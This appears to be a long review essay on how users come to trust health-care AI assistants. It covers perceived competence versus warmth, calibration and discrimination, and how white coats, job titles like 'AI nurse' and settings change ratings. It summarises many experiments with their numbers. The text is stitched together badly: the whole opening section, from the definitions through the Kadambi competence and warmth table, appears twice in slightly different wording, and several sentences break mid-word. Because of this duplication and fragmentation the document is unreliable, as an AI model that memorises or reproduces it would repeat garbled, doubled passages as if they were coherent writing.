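# Trust and perceived safety in health-care AI assistants: when users read guidance as expert and when as supportive

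## What it means to trust a health assistant, and to trust it the right amount

A health-care AI assistant is software that gives health guidance in conversation, through text, voice or an animated figure on a screen. Many run on a large language model, the kind of AI trained on text that is also used in general chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask them about symptoms, test results and medicines, and some people simply want company. An assistant's benefit depends partly on the quality of its guidance and partly on whether users believe it. Many things besides quality affect whether they do.

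Suppose a woman types that her chest has felt tight since lunch and asks whether to worry. The reply says that tightness lasting more than a few minutes can come from the heart, and that she should call an ambulance now. This same reply could come from the "virtual nurse" on her hospital's website or from a wellness companion, an app she opens most evenings to talk through her day. The advice is equally good either way, but she will probably read it as an instruction from the virtual nurse, whereas from the companion she may read it as concern, which is easier to appreciate without acting on. She might instead trust the companion more, because its replies have been kind for months, and suspect the hospital of trying to avoid blame.

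Trust in a health assistant involves two judgements. Perceived competence is how much a user believes the source knows what it is talking about. Perceived benevolence, which many researchers call warmth, is how much she believes it cares and means well. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, trace this distinction to earlier communication research on credibility, where people judge separately whether a speaker knows the truth and whether the speaker will tell it. Questionnaires measure the two with plain words. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses intelligent, capable and effective for competence, and kind, friendly, warm and sociable for warmth. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, use pairs of opposites such as expert and inexpert, or trustworthy and untrustworthy.

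Users read guidance as expert when they see its source as highly competent, and as supportive when they see it as highly benevolent. Patients may read a good family doctor's guidance both ways, but the two readings invite different behaviour. A user who reads guidance as expert has a reason to accept what she cannot check, while one who reads it as supportive can take the encouragement and still leave the medical decision to herself or a doctor.

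### Moving competence and warmth separately

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tried to shift one judgement at a time. In the relevant half of their experiment, 58 people, mostly of student age, chatted with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers instructed it to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, varying the two independently. Each participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations, then rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. For closeness, participants picked the pair of overlapping circles that best showed their relationship with the AI.

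| Rating | Change from minimal to maximal competence | Change from minimal to maximal warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Closeness | +0.41 | +0.76 |
| Human-likeness | no reliable change | +1.31 |

Competence mainly affected usefulness and trust, while warmth had more effect on closeness and on how human the assistant seemed. The step from minimal to medium competence accounted for 1.97 of the 2.31-point gain in trust. If that holds elsewhere, an assistant that seems moderately capable already gets most of the trust it is going to get.

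Warmth also affected judgements of competence, and vice versa. Turning warmth up to the maximum raised perceived competence by 0.40 points, and turning competence up raised perceived warmth by 0.86 points.

I would not carry these numbers straight over to medicine.

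## What it means to trust a health assistant, and to trust it the right amount

A health-care AI assistant is software that gives health guidance in conversation, through text, voice or an animated figure on a screen. Many run on a large language model, a type of AI trained on text that also powers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these assistants about symptoms, test results and medicines, and some people just want company. How much an assistant helps depends partly on the quality of its guidance and partly on whether users believe it, which depends on many things besides its quality.

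A woman types that her chest has felt tight since lunch and asks whether to worry. The reply says that tightness lasting more than a few minutes can come from the heart, and that she should call an ambulance now. The same words are equally good advice whether they come from the "virtual nurse" on her hospital's website or from a wellness companion, an app she opens most evenings to talk through her day. But she will probably read them as an instruction from the virtual nurse, whereas from the companion she may read them as concern, which is easier to appreciate without acting on it. She could also trust the companion more, because it has been kind to her for months, and suspect the hospital of protecting itself from liability.

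Trust in a health assistant involves two judgements. Perceived competence is how far a user believes that the source knows what it is talking about. Perceived benevolence, which many researchers call warmth, is how far the user believes that it cares and means well. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, trace this distinction to earlier communication research on credibility, where people judge separately whether a speaker knows the truth and whether the speaker will tell it. Questionnaires also measure the two separately. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses "intelligent", "capable" and "effective" for competence, and "kind", "friendly", "warm" and "sociable" for warmth. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, used pairs of opposites such as "expert" and "inexpert", or "trustworthy" and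 "untrustworthy".

Users read guidance as expert when they see the assistant as highly competent, and as supportive when they see it as highly benevolent. Patients read a good family doctor's guidance as both. But a user who reads guidance as expert has a reason to accept what she cannot check, while one who reads it as supportive can take the encouragement and still make the medical decision herself or leave it to a doctor.

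### Moving competence and warmth separately

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tried to change one judgement at a time. In the relevant half of their experiment, 58 people, mostly of student age, chatted with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers instructed it to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and varied the two independently. Each participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations and then rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. Participants rated closeness by picking the pair of overlapping circles that best showed their relationship with the AI.

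| Rating | Change from minimal to maximal competence | Change from minimal to maximal warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Closeness | +0.41 | +0.76 |
| Human-likeness | no reliable change | +1.31 |

Competence mainly affected usefulness and trust, while warmth did more for closeness and the sense of a human presence. Raising competence from minimal to medium accounted for 1.97 of the 2.31-point gain in trust. If that holds elsewhere, users will give an assistant that seems moderately capable most of the trust they would give one that seems highly capable. Each quality also affected how users judged the other. Raising warmth to the maximum increased perceived competence by 0.40 points, and raising competence increased perceived warmth by 0.86.

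These numbers do not apply directly to medicine. Participants talked about biology, nineteenth-century US history, healthy living or relationships, not medical advice. The bigger problem is that the instruction to be less competent changed the answers themselves, presumably for the worse, so people who trusted them less may have been right to do so. A white coat or a job title, by contrast, can raise perceived competence without changing the answer, so nothing in the answer justifies the extra trust.

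The topic also matters. In the same experiment, people felt closer to the chatbot when the topic was personal (2.51 against 1.68), but they did not trust it more. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 500 US adults how comfortable they would feel using a chatbot, and using a search engine, for five health tasks. Emotional companionship was the only task for which every group felt more comfortable with the chatbot than with the search engine. The chatbot did worst on medical questions.

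### Trust, reliance and two kinds of safety

Everyday speech uses "trust" for both a feeling and an act, but research on automation separates them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which in health means following the guidance. Lack of time, the effort involved and confidence in her own judgement can also affect whether she relies on the agent. The woman with the tight chest may trust the virtual nurse and still not call, because an ambulance outside the house would embarrass her. Because it is two in the morning, she may also follow a companion she does not much trust. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds reported using AI regularly and fewer than half were willing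 to trust it.

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Zhou and colleagues used eleven statements, some about competence, honesty and benevolence and others about willingness to act, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information they supplied me". *Healthcare Voice AI Assistants* (Zhan, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three beliefs in its trust scale for assistants such as Alexa. To measure reliance, researchers need a decision that can change. Logs of real conversations are of limited help because they show what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

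In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the UK decide on a flood-protection budget for an invented city, talk to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decide again. Greetings, praise and emojis made the assistant seem warmer and affected how much participants' confidence in the experts changed, but had no detectable effect on trust ratings or decisions. With every version of the assistant, 54 to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

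Perceived safety is a user's belief that following the guidance will not cause harm. Zhou and colleagues' eleven statements do not cover harm directly; the closest ones are about whether people would feel comfortable acting on the information. Actual safety is a property of the guidance, so establishing it requires reading the answers, not surveying users. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis health advice* counts an answer as unsafe if any statement in it could plausibly contribute to harm, for instance by delaying an examination or encouraging misuse of a medicine. A similar study on shingles, *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, classed 66 of 230 answers (29%) as potentially unsafe despite favourable quality ratings. This is not the everyday rate, because the researchers deliberately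 included dangerous situations among the questions.

A questionnaire can also miss reliance even when everyone answers honestly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave undergraduates reasoning puzzles and an AI adviser. On the first four puzzles, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On a fifth puzzle, which the participant was unsure about, it argued against whatever the participant had first answered. When nobody revealed the correct answers along the way, participants rated the all-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the all-right one, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. They still switched answers 89% of the time when their adviser had always been wrong, compared with 90% when it had always been right.

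In an otherwise identical experiment with feedback after every puzzle, the figures were 95% and 61%. These results may not carry over to health advice, since the experiment used puzzles rather than symptoms and the adviser had been told to persuade. But health care often lacks the prompt feedback that helped in the experiment. If the woman's tightness eases by evening, she has learned very little about whether the advice was good.

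### Calibration in numbers

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in guidance, or reliance on it, matches the quality of that guidance. Over-trust means trusting or following guidance more than its quality warrants. Too little trust is also a problem, because a person who ignores a correct instruction to call an ambulance does not benefit from it.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 of them are right. User A follows 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. User B follows 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. User C follows 80% of everything.

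| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | All answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 72 | 18 | 90 | 0 points |
| User B | 76 | 4 | 80 | 75 points |
| User C | 64 | 16 | 80 | 0 points |

Discrimination is the rate at which a person follows right answers minus the rate at which she follows wrong ones. Lee and See's similar term, resolution, refers to how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

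User C follows 80% of the answers of an assistant that is right 80% of the time, so her overall reliance matches its accuracy. User B also follows 80%, but out of 100 answers C accepts 16 wrong ones and B accepts 4. If p is the share of answers that are right, h the rate at which a user follows right answers and f the rate at which she follows wrong ones, then her overall reliance is R = ph + (1 − p)f and her discrimination is d = h − f, which gives f = R − pd. For B that is 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.20, and for C it is 0.80 − 0 = 0.80. R alone therefore doesn't determine f, which is the rate that matters for harm. An average trust score is even less informative about f, because it usually comes from questions about the assistant as a whole rather than about particular answers.

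Zhou and colleagues' main result was that participants who read structured information about the risks of language models scored 2.73 out of 5 on trust, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only a standard disclaimer. Their confidence in deciding when to use such a model did not rise. The lower trust score could mean that they would reject more wrong answers, more right ones, or both.

To measure discrimination, researchers show people answers of known quality. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) gave 115 people fifteen chatbot answers about five complaints, including chest pain. Depending on the answer, 62 to 87% of participants judged a right answer accurate, and 11 to 36% judged a wrong one accurate. The averages were about 75% and 23%, a respectable discrimination of about 53 points. Even so, 27% accepted the wrong answer about chest pain. The study measured opinions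 about imagined cases rather than reliance, and the researchers labelled the answers right or wrong themselves, without a clinician's check. Physicians also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output over one's own judgement or other evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose own answer had been right resisted wrong advice only 64.6% of the time.

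### Validation, and the cues that stand in for it

Few users can tell right answers from wrong ones unaided, so much depends on prior validation, which means testing that an assistant is accurate and safe with its intended users for its intended purpose. A trial showing that a companion chatbot eases loneliness gives no evidence that it handles questions about chest pain safely. Testing also needs to involve the intended users, because experts who grade replies to well-written questions do not learn what frightened people type or what they do next. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* partly meets this standard. It combined ratings from people who used chatbots for rheumatic diseases in real life with a check of correctness and safety under rheumatologists' guidance. A full test of calibration would also record which answers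 users followed.

Supportive assistants need validation as much as expert ones. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* describes calibrated trust in a mental-health chatbot as seeing it as useful for limited support while recognising that it cannot diagnose or handle a crisis. A design change that raises trust without making users more aware of these limits may also increase over-reliance.

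What users actually see is seldom the validation. They see cues, and four kinds recur in the cases that follow:

- appearance, such as an avatar's white coat
- title, such as "AI nurse"
- institution, meaning the hospital, company or health service behind the assistant
- support role, the way of helping that an assistant has instructions to adopt, such as informing, coaching or listening

Unlike a support role, a coat, a title or a logo doesn't change the wording of the advice, and it accompanies wrong answers as well as right ones. It will therefore most likely raise or lower h and f together, so that a user relies more or less on the assistant without getting better at discriminating between right and wrong answers. A cue that varies from answer to answer can improve discrimination. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), explanations chosen to match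 the model's confidence improved people's calibration as well as their discrimination. A fixed cue can still be valid evidence about the assistant as a whole. If the hospital has validated its virtual nurse and nobody has validated the companion, the woman with the tight chest has good reason to rely more on the nurse, even when both give her the same answer.

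## White coats and consulting rooms: how a virtual guide's appearance changes its ratings

In the US survey *Public Perceptions of Physician Attire and Professionalism in the US*, respondents rated models in white coats 4.9 for experience on average, and models in fleece jackets 3.1. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, so the gap was 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of jacket. A white coat on a real person is also decent evidence that they work in medicine, since hospitals issue the coats to staff, but an animated health guide wears one only because its designer chose it.

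### The same exercise advice in a coat and in a hoodie

Tohyama, Momosaki and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Avatar Appearance on the Persuasiveness of a Short Video*, tested whether a white coat also has an effect when an avatar, an animated human figure, wears it. They made a two-minute video for Japanese viewers about why exercise matters and how to get more of it. The avatar presented it in either a white coat or a hoodie. Each outfit had a male and a female version with a matching voice, and nothing else differed. The 309 participants, aged 18 to 59, each watched one version and then answered questionnaires. Nobody told them the avatar's profession. The avatar could not answer questions, so it was more like a television presenter than a full assistant.

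Participants rated how persuasive the video was and how acceptable they found the avatar. They also rated their exercise self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could exercise even when tired, stressed, short of time or facing bad weather.

| Measure (possible range) | White coat (160 people) | Hoodie (149 people) | Difference | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness (9–63) | 40.79 | 38.48 | 2.31 | 0.23 |
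| Acceptability (5–50) | 28.29 | 25.30 | 2.99 | 0.30 |
| Exercise self-efficacy (4–20) | 10.43 | 10.04 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

The standardised effect is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, pooled over the two groups. For persuasiveness, that is 2.31 / 10.02 = 0.23. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.23 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the coat would give a higher score than one who saw the hoodie about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For acceptability, the figure would be about 58%.

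Even these small effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for persuasiveness runs from about 0.01 to 0.45, so the true effect could be close to nothing. The interval for self-efficacy, or people's confidence that they would exercise, runs from about −0.13 to 0.32. The coat therefore had no detectable effect on self-efficacy, though a small one remains possible. Tohyama and colleagues suggest that two minutes was too short to change people's confidence, or that the content didn't suit everyone's readiness to exercise. A simpler explanation may be that a coat gives viewers some reason to believe what the speaker says about the benefits of exercise without making them more confident that they will exercise themselves.

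All four videos gave the same ordinary advice to move more, so people who found one version slightly more persuasive were hardly over-trusting it. The experiment can't show whether people would have been less likely to notice a mistake if the guide giving the advice wore a white coat.

The participants were also an unusual group, recruited through an account on X with about 1,800 followers, and 64% were health-care students or professionals. Many of them presumably wear a white coat or expect to, which could make them respect it either more or less than the public does. The researchers also didn't enforce the random assignment. They gave participants the four videos in shuffled order and told them to watch only the top one and report its number.

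The biggest complication is that the effect appeared in only half the sample. About half the participants had experience with avatars, meaning they regularly watched animated streamers or often used avatars in games.

| Group and measure | White coat | Hoodie | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar experience: persuasiveness | 42.03 | 35.40 | 0.60 |
| Avatar experience: acceptability | 30.67 | 22.76 | 0.76 |
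| No avatar experience: persuasiveness | 39.71 | 41.59 | −0.23 |
| No avatar experience: acceptability | 26.20 | 27.88 | −0.18 |

The coat made no clear difference to people without avatar experience, since the two negative effects are within the range of chance. The difference between experienced and inexperienced viewers is much harder to attribute to chance. The coat's effect on persuasiveness was 8.5 points higher among experienced viewers, nearly four times the standard error of that difference.

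Tohyama and colleagues think that experienced viewers may pay more attention to avatars and so respond more to how they look, but the averages suggest that most of the effect may come from lower ratings for the hoodie. The coat scored about the same with both halves, at 42.03 and 39.71, while the hoodie averaged 41.59 among inexperienced viewers and 35.40 among experienced ones. People who watch animated streamers have seen plenty of avatars in casual clothes, and perhaps they took this one for an entertainer.

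### Expert, supportive or both

The acceptability score adds up ratings of the avatar's knowledge, trustworthiness, care, approachability and comfort. Knowledge is about competence, while care, approachability and comfort are closer to warmth, so a three-point gain in the total could mean that the coat made the avatar look more expert, more supportive or both.

Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues (2025) asked about competence and warmth separately in *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels*. In their experiment, 47 people in Germany, with an average age of 27, filled in a health questionnaire while six avatars took turns reading the questions aloud. Two avatars were doctors in medical clothes, a man and a woman. Two wore casual clothes, one was a woman in Goth style, and one was a beaver.

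The doctor avatars scored 3.94 and 3.87 out of 5 for competence, while the casually dressed man scored 3.13. Clothing clearly affected competence ratings for both male and female avatars, and the effect was larger for the men. It had no overall effect on warmth ratings, but participants rated the female doctor as less warm than the casually dressed woman. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the broader test of whether clothing affected men's and women's warmth ratings differently was not significant (p = 0.074). Professional clothes made the avatars look more expert but no more supportive, and may have made the woman look less supportive.

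When participants chose an avatar for this kind of questionnaire, 28 picked one of the doctors and 14 picked one of the two casually dressed avatars. Their favourites also scored higher on competence (4.02) than on warmth (3.51). But these avatars only read out questions, so users had little need of comfort. The doctors also had "Dr." in their names, which may partly explain these results.

A medical prop can also affect judgements of character. Jiwa, Millett and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of the Presence of Medical Equipment in Images on Viewers' Perceptions*, showed photographs of the same man with different medical equipment to 168 people waiting in Australian pharmacies. A stethoscope alone multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 2.6 for honesty and 2.3 for trustworthiness. Surgical scrubs alone had no reliable effect, and some respondents apparently did not recognise them.

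Viewers probably inferred from the stethoscope that the man was a doctor and then credited him with a doctor's reputation for honesty, since a stethoscope is not itself evidence of honesty. Jiwa and colleagues acknowledge that viewers may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Everyone saw the man first without equipment and then with more and more of it. Such guessing might explain why ratings rose with the number of items, but it explains less well why the stethoscope did better than the scrubs.

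When viewers explain their response to a white coat, they mention both knowledge and sincerity. In *How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?*, Ozono, Schindler and colleagues asked 66 Japanese, German, Russian and Egyptian participants to rate how willing they would be to accept health advice from each of twelve avatars, six in white coats and six in T-shirts. The avatars in coats took the top six places in all four national groups.

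The coats also made the avatars look older. The designers meant all twelve to look in their late twenties, but Russian participants put the Asian man at about 24 in his coat and 19 in his T-shirt, and Egyptian participants put him at 28 and 19. Many participants said they trusted older-looking avatars more because age suggests experience. Some of the coat's effect may therefore come from making the avatar look older, which a designer could also do in other ways, such as by adding a beard.

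### The assistant for colorectal screening

In these experiments, the researchers chose the outfits themselves. In *Key changes to improve social presence of a virtual health assistant*, Vilaro, Wilson-Howard and colleagues (2021) instead based their assistant's outfit on users' complaints. The assistant was an animated Black woman who encouraged people to screen for colorectal cancer with a stool test at home. The team developed her with 53 Black women, mostly in their fifties and sixties, from a largely rural part of the southern United States.

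The researchers dressed the assistant casually because they first thought that users would like a community health worker. The women found this unacceptable. They preferred a white coat to scrubs, and a doctor to a nurse or a lay health worker. The team added a white coat in the second of three interactive versions. By contrast, participants in *A Realistic Talking Human Embodied Agent Mobile Phone Intervention*, which concerned HIV medication, welcomed the option of casual clothes, though they too expected professional dress as the default.

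These stated preferences are clear, but the questionnaire results give the coat less support. The women rated their agreement with "The virtual human looked like an expert" from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The median was 3 for both the first version, without the coat, and the second, with it. It improved to 2 only with the third version, which also had the coat. By then the team had given the assistant a smile, smoothed her furrowed brow, changed her hair and used motion capture to make her movements more natural. Users had found the second version's gestures distracting, and perhaps these and her furrowed brow kept her from looking like an expert despite the coat.

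These medians are weak evidence, though. Only 11, 8 and 21 women tested the three versions, and each woman saw just one. The improvement from the second version to the third was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The women who tested the first version also had more education and higher incomes than those who tested the third.

Some of the women who tried early versions said they would trust the assistant even though they don't usually trust doctors, because they thought a computer would have more information and would pass it on without bias. They may have wanted a doctor's knowledge without a doctor's prejudices, which would reconcile their distrust of doctors with the demand for a white coat. Others were glad that the assistant did not single them out by race or age. For patients with bad experiences of medicine, not being singled out may matter more than a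 white coat.

### Rooms and therapists

There is less evidence about the room behind the guide. In *Perception and Decision-Making in Virtual Telepsychology Spaces and Professionals*, Lobato Rincón, Medina Sánchez and Tovar Bordón (2025) asked 310 adults which pictures they would prefer in an app for video therapy. They recruited participants mainly through an online therapy service in Spain. Given a plain office, an office with some plants and decoration, and an open space with wooden furniture and a view of nature, participants most often chose the second. This preference was clear among people over 39 but weak among younger ones. When participants chose between two extremes, all age groups favoured more plants and more furniture. Blue was the favourite colour for the setting, and hardly anyone wanted red.

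People can prefer a room without trusting the therapist in it, and the study did not measure trust. The therapists were also human rather than virtual. A calm room might still make people more willing to stay and talk to an assistant they use for comfort, but the study gives no evidence that it would make them more willing to accept a diagnosis.

The same participants chose between formal and casual versions of a therapist. Younger people preferred the formally dressed woman. The paper's findings on male therapists are contradictory. In the results section, younger people chose formal dress and people over 50 chose casual dress, but the discussion section reports the reverse. The casual man also had a beard, which Lobato Rincón and colleagues say might itself suggest intelligence and professionalism. The choice of male therapist therefore doesn't show what an assistant should wear.

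Clothes seem to have an effect even outside a clinical setting. Ashrafi and colleagues placed all their avatars in a cosy wooden hut with couches, and the doctors still looked more competent. Copying a clinic too faithfully can put people off. The colorectal-screening assistant originally had a virtual waiting room, which Vilaro and colleagues removed after one woman objected that waiting and signing in would make her give up.

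### Robots whose looks made no difference

*The AI of the Beholder* (2025) found no effect of appearance on trust in two studies of health-care robots. In the first, 87 people observed robots whose appearance varied, without any medical situation. In the second, 177 people consulted a robot doctor in virtual reality, and the researchers also varied how serious the diagnosis and treatment were. Trust depended on that seriousness, on how competent the robot seemed, and on the participant's personality and attitudes.

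Perceived competence mattered both here and in the white-coat studies, so the findings need not conflict. A white coat is a conventional sign of medical training, so it can raise perceived competence, which contributed most to trust in the experiment with Kadambi's chatbot. A robot's shape has no such conventional meaning, so one robot may look sleeker or more human than another without looking better qualified. If this explanation is right, designers can expect appearance to affect trust only when it gives users a reason, good or bad, to think the guide knows more.

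The robot studies could also have missed a small effect. If each of the 177 people had met only one of two robot designs, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations. It would probably have missed an effect of 0.23, the size Tohyama and colleagues found for persuasiveness.

The effect of a white coat also depends a lot on whether people see the alternatives. Participants who rate twelve avatars in a row will almost certainly notice that half of them wear coats, and they may feel that they ought to prefer the doctors. Ozono and colleagues report p-values below one in a million for every national group, including one of just 11 Germans. The test they used cannot produce such a low value from 11 people, so they must have treated each person's ratings of different avatars as if they came from different people. The preference is probably real,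 but these p-values overstate how certain it is. Patients normally meet only one assistant, so the small effect in the exercise video is the better guide to what a coat would do in practice.

The medical situation may weaken the effect further. Viewers of a two-minute video about taking the stairs have few reasons to accept or reject its advice apart from who seems to be talking, while a patient facing a serious diagnosis has more to think about. Still, in trials of AI avatars that gave instructions after dental treatment, Benadof (2026) found that the avatar's visual realism and gender affected patients' trust and their intention to comply. Women reported a stronger intention to comply when the avatar was a man. Comprehension stayed high throughout, so it did not explain these differences.

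The best outfit also depends on the health topic. In *Optimizing appreciation and persuasion of embodied conversational agents for health behavior change*, Kramer, van Velsen and colleagues (2023) tested three animated guides on three health topics with 732 older adults. Participants found a guide more persuasive and were more willing to use it when its appearance matched the topic, but they did not rate its personality any higher. Some participants in the study by Ozono and colleagues said that the avatars in T-shirts looked like gym trainers and could give professional health advice. A tracksuit might have worked as well as a coat in the exercise video. Patients' preferences for what real doctors wear also vary by specialty. They preferred white coats in ophthalmology and scrubs in breast radiology, according to OR Manager's (2025) summary of a systematic review.

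Looking like a doctor can also be a disadvantage, because people expect a doctor to answer for the advice. In *The detachment of responsibility*, Wang, Wu and Ni (2026) showed 211 Chinese participants a message about screening for pancreatic cancer. It came either from a real person or from that person's digital double, who appeared as a doctor or as a blogger. People were less willing to follow the message when it came from the double, partly because they saw the double as less responsible for it. This loss of perceived responsibility was greater for the doctor than for the blogger.

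## "Personal doctor", "AI nurse" or ChatGPT: what a job title does

A job title is even easier to add than a white coat, because an assistant with no face can introduce itself as a doctor or a nurse and leave the rest of its answer unchanged. Two experiments from June 2026 tested such titles, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people trusted ChatGPT more as a "healthcare assistant" than as a "personal doctor". In the other, people's ratings did not depend on whether advice came from a specialised "AI nurse" or from ordinary ChatGPT.

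### A doctor who diagnoses and an assistant who explains

Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in healthcare*, asked 98 people in the UK to imagine themselves as the patients in twelve short exchanges with ChatGPT. Participants read replies fixed in advance and did not use the real chatbot.

In six of the exchanges, the patient listed symptoms and asked what was wrong. ChatGPT began with "I'm your personal doctor" and gave a diagnosis. In the other six, a human doctor had already made the diagnosis, usually with the help of a test, and the patient asked ChatGPT whether it was right or what it meant. ChatGPT began these replies with "I'm your healthcare assistant".

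The replies also differed in how they supported the answer. In each role, two replies gave reasons, two put ChatGPT's confidence at 81%, and two gave only the answer. The 81% figure came from earlier research on ChatGPT's accuracy in a medical examination. Participants rated their trust by scoring seven statements, such as "ChatGPT is providing the information I need", from 1 to 5.

| ChatGPT's reply | Trust in the "healthcare assistant" | Trust in the "personal doctor" | Difference |
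|---|---|---|---|
| With reasons | 3.14 | 2.66 | +0.48 |
| With 81% confidence | 2.89 | 2.85 | +0.04 |
| Bare answer | 2.75 | 2.85 | −0.10 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.79 | +0.14 |

The test statistic for the average difference, F(1, 97) = 12.40, compares the difference between the two roles with how much that difference varied from person to person. If the roles made no difference, a value this high would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The effect is modest, with a standardised size of √(12.40 / 98) = 0.36. This means that about 64% of participants trusted the assistant more, if their individual differences follow a bell curve. Both averages were slightly below 3, the neutral point, so participants were not keen on ChatGPT in either role.

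The assistant's lead in trust comes entirely from the replies with reasons. With a confidence figure, the two roles scored almost the same, and with a bare answer, participants trusted the "doctor" slightly more (p = 0.045). Compared with a bare answer, reasons raised trust in the assistant by 0.39 points and lowered trust in the doctor by 0.19. Participants' intention to use ChatGPT for health care followed much the same pattern. It was 3.23 for the assistant and 2.73 for the doctor with reasons, and 2.81 and 2.94 with bare answers.

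Oddly, the doctor lost trust by giving reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that detailed reasoning about a diagnosis feels intrusive, as if the system had deeper access to the patient's personal information. Participants rated their privacy lower when the doctor gave reasons (3.79) than when it gave a bare answer (4.02). But they rated their privacy higher when the assistant gave reasons (4.05) than when it didn't (3.83), and the patients revealed equally personal details to both. Perhaps participants liked some replies better than others and rated everything about them accordingly.

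The replies suggest why. When the "doctor" diagnosed diabetes, it said little more than that the symptoms fit and that high blood sugar can cause them. It didn't recommend a blood test. When it told a 19-year-old that she was probably pregnant, it first mentioned nicotine withdrawal as another possible cause. Readers of these reasons can see that the diagnosis depends on a few sentences of description, whereas "you have eczema" gives them no reasoning to question. The assistant could cite better evidence, a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis and a monitoring device for sleep apnoea, and it told both patients what might come next.

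If this explanation is right, participants were fairly well calibrated. A diagnosis from symptoms alone is less certain than one a doctor has made after a test, and participants could see this weakness from the reasons given.

Wang and colleagues instead recommend that designers avoid overly detailed justifications when an AI gives a diagnosis, and offer fuller explanations when it only explains one. This makes sense for a designer who wants as much trust as possible, but it is bad advice for patients, because reasons are one of the few things they or their doctors can check. Leaving them out would slightly increase patients' trust in the diagnosis without making it more reliable.

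### The same advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Landrum and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only who had supposedly given it. In July 2025, they randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to one of three sources:

- Nurse Dobson, a licensed human nurse who answers through an online patient portal
- an "AI nurse", a generative AI with custom training on medical data that simulates a health-care professional
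- ChatGPT, with a description of it as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use

Each participant read three conversations between that source and a fictional patient. In the first, the patient is trying to lower their cholesterol and asks about eating eggs. Some participants saw intuitive advice, which matched what most people expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat. Others saw counterintuitive advice, which allowed full-fat dairy and recommended fewer carbohydrates.

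In the second scenario, a patient with chest discomfort asks whether to go to the emergency room. The intuitive advice was to go immediately, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Landrum and colleagues meant both kinds of advice to be accurate.

The third conversation was about whether to freeze one's eggs, and the researchers varied the values behind the advice. A neutral version kept to the medical facts, a conservative-leaning one favoured starting a family and conceiving naturally, and a liberal-leaning one emphasised a woman's autonomy.

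| Rating (scale) | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| The patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations, while participants rated the source itself after all three conversations. The human nurse scored highest on every measure, but both AI sources still scored above the midpoint for competence and benevolence, and on average participants thought the patient should take the AI sources' advice.

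People rated the human nurse higher than the AI nurse by 0.58 standard deviations for competence and 0.50 for benevolence. The difference works out to a little under 0.4 for the credibility of the advice and about 0.25 for whether the patient should follow it. The source therefore seems to have affected people's views of the adviser more than their views of what the patient should do. Part of this decline may come from the measures, because a single question with four possible answers is less precise than a scale with several items.

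Other research also suggests that a human label brings only a small advantage. In a laboratory study by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, trust averaged 3.80 for health information labelled as coming from human professionals and 3.67 for information labelled as coming from AI. The difference held regardless of which had actually written it.

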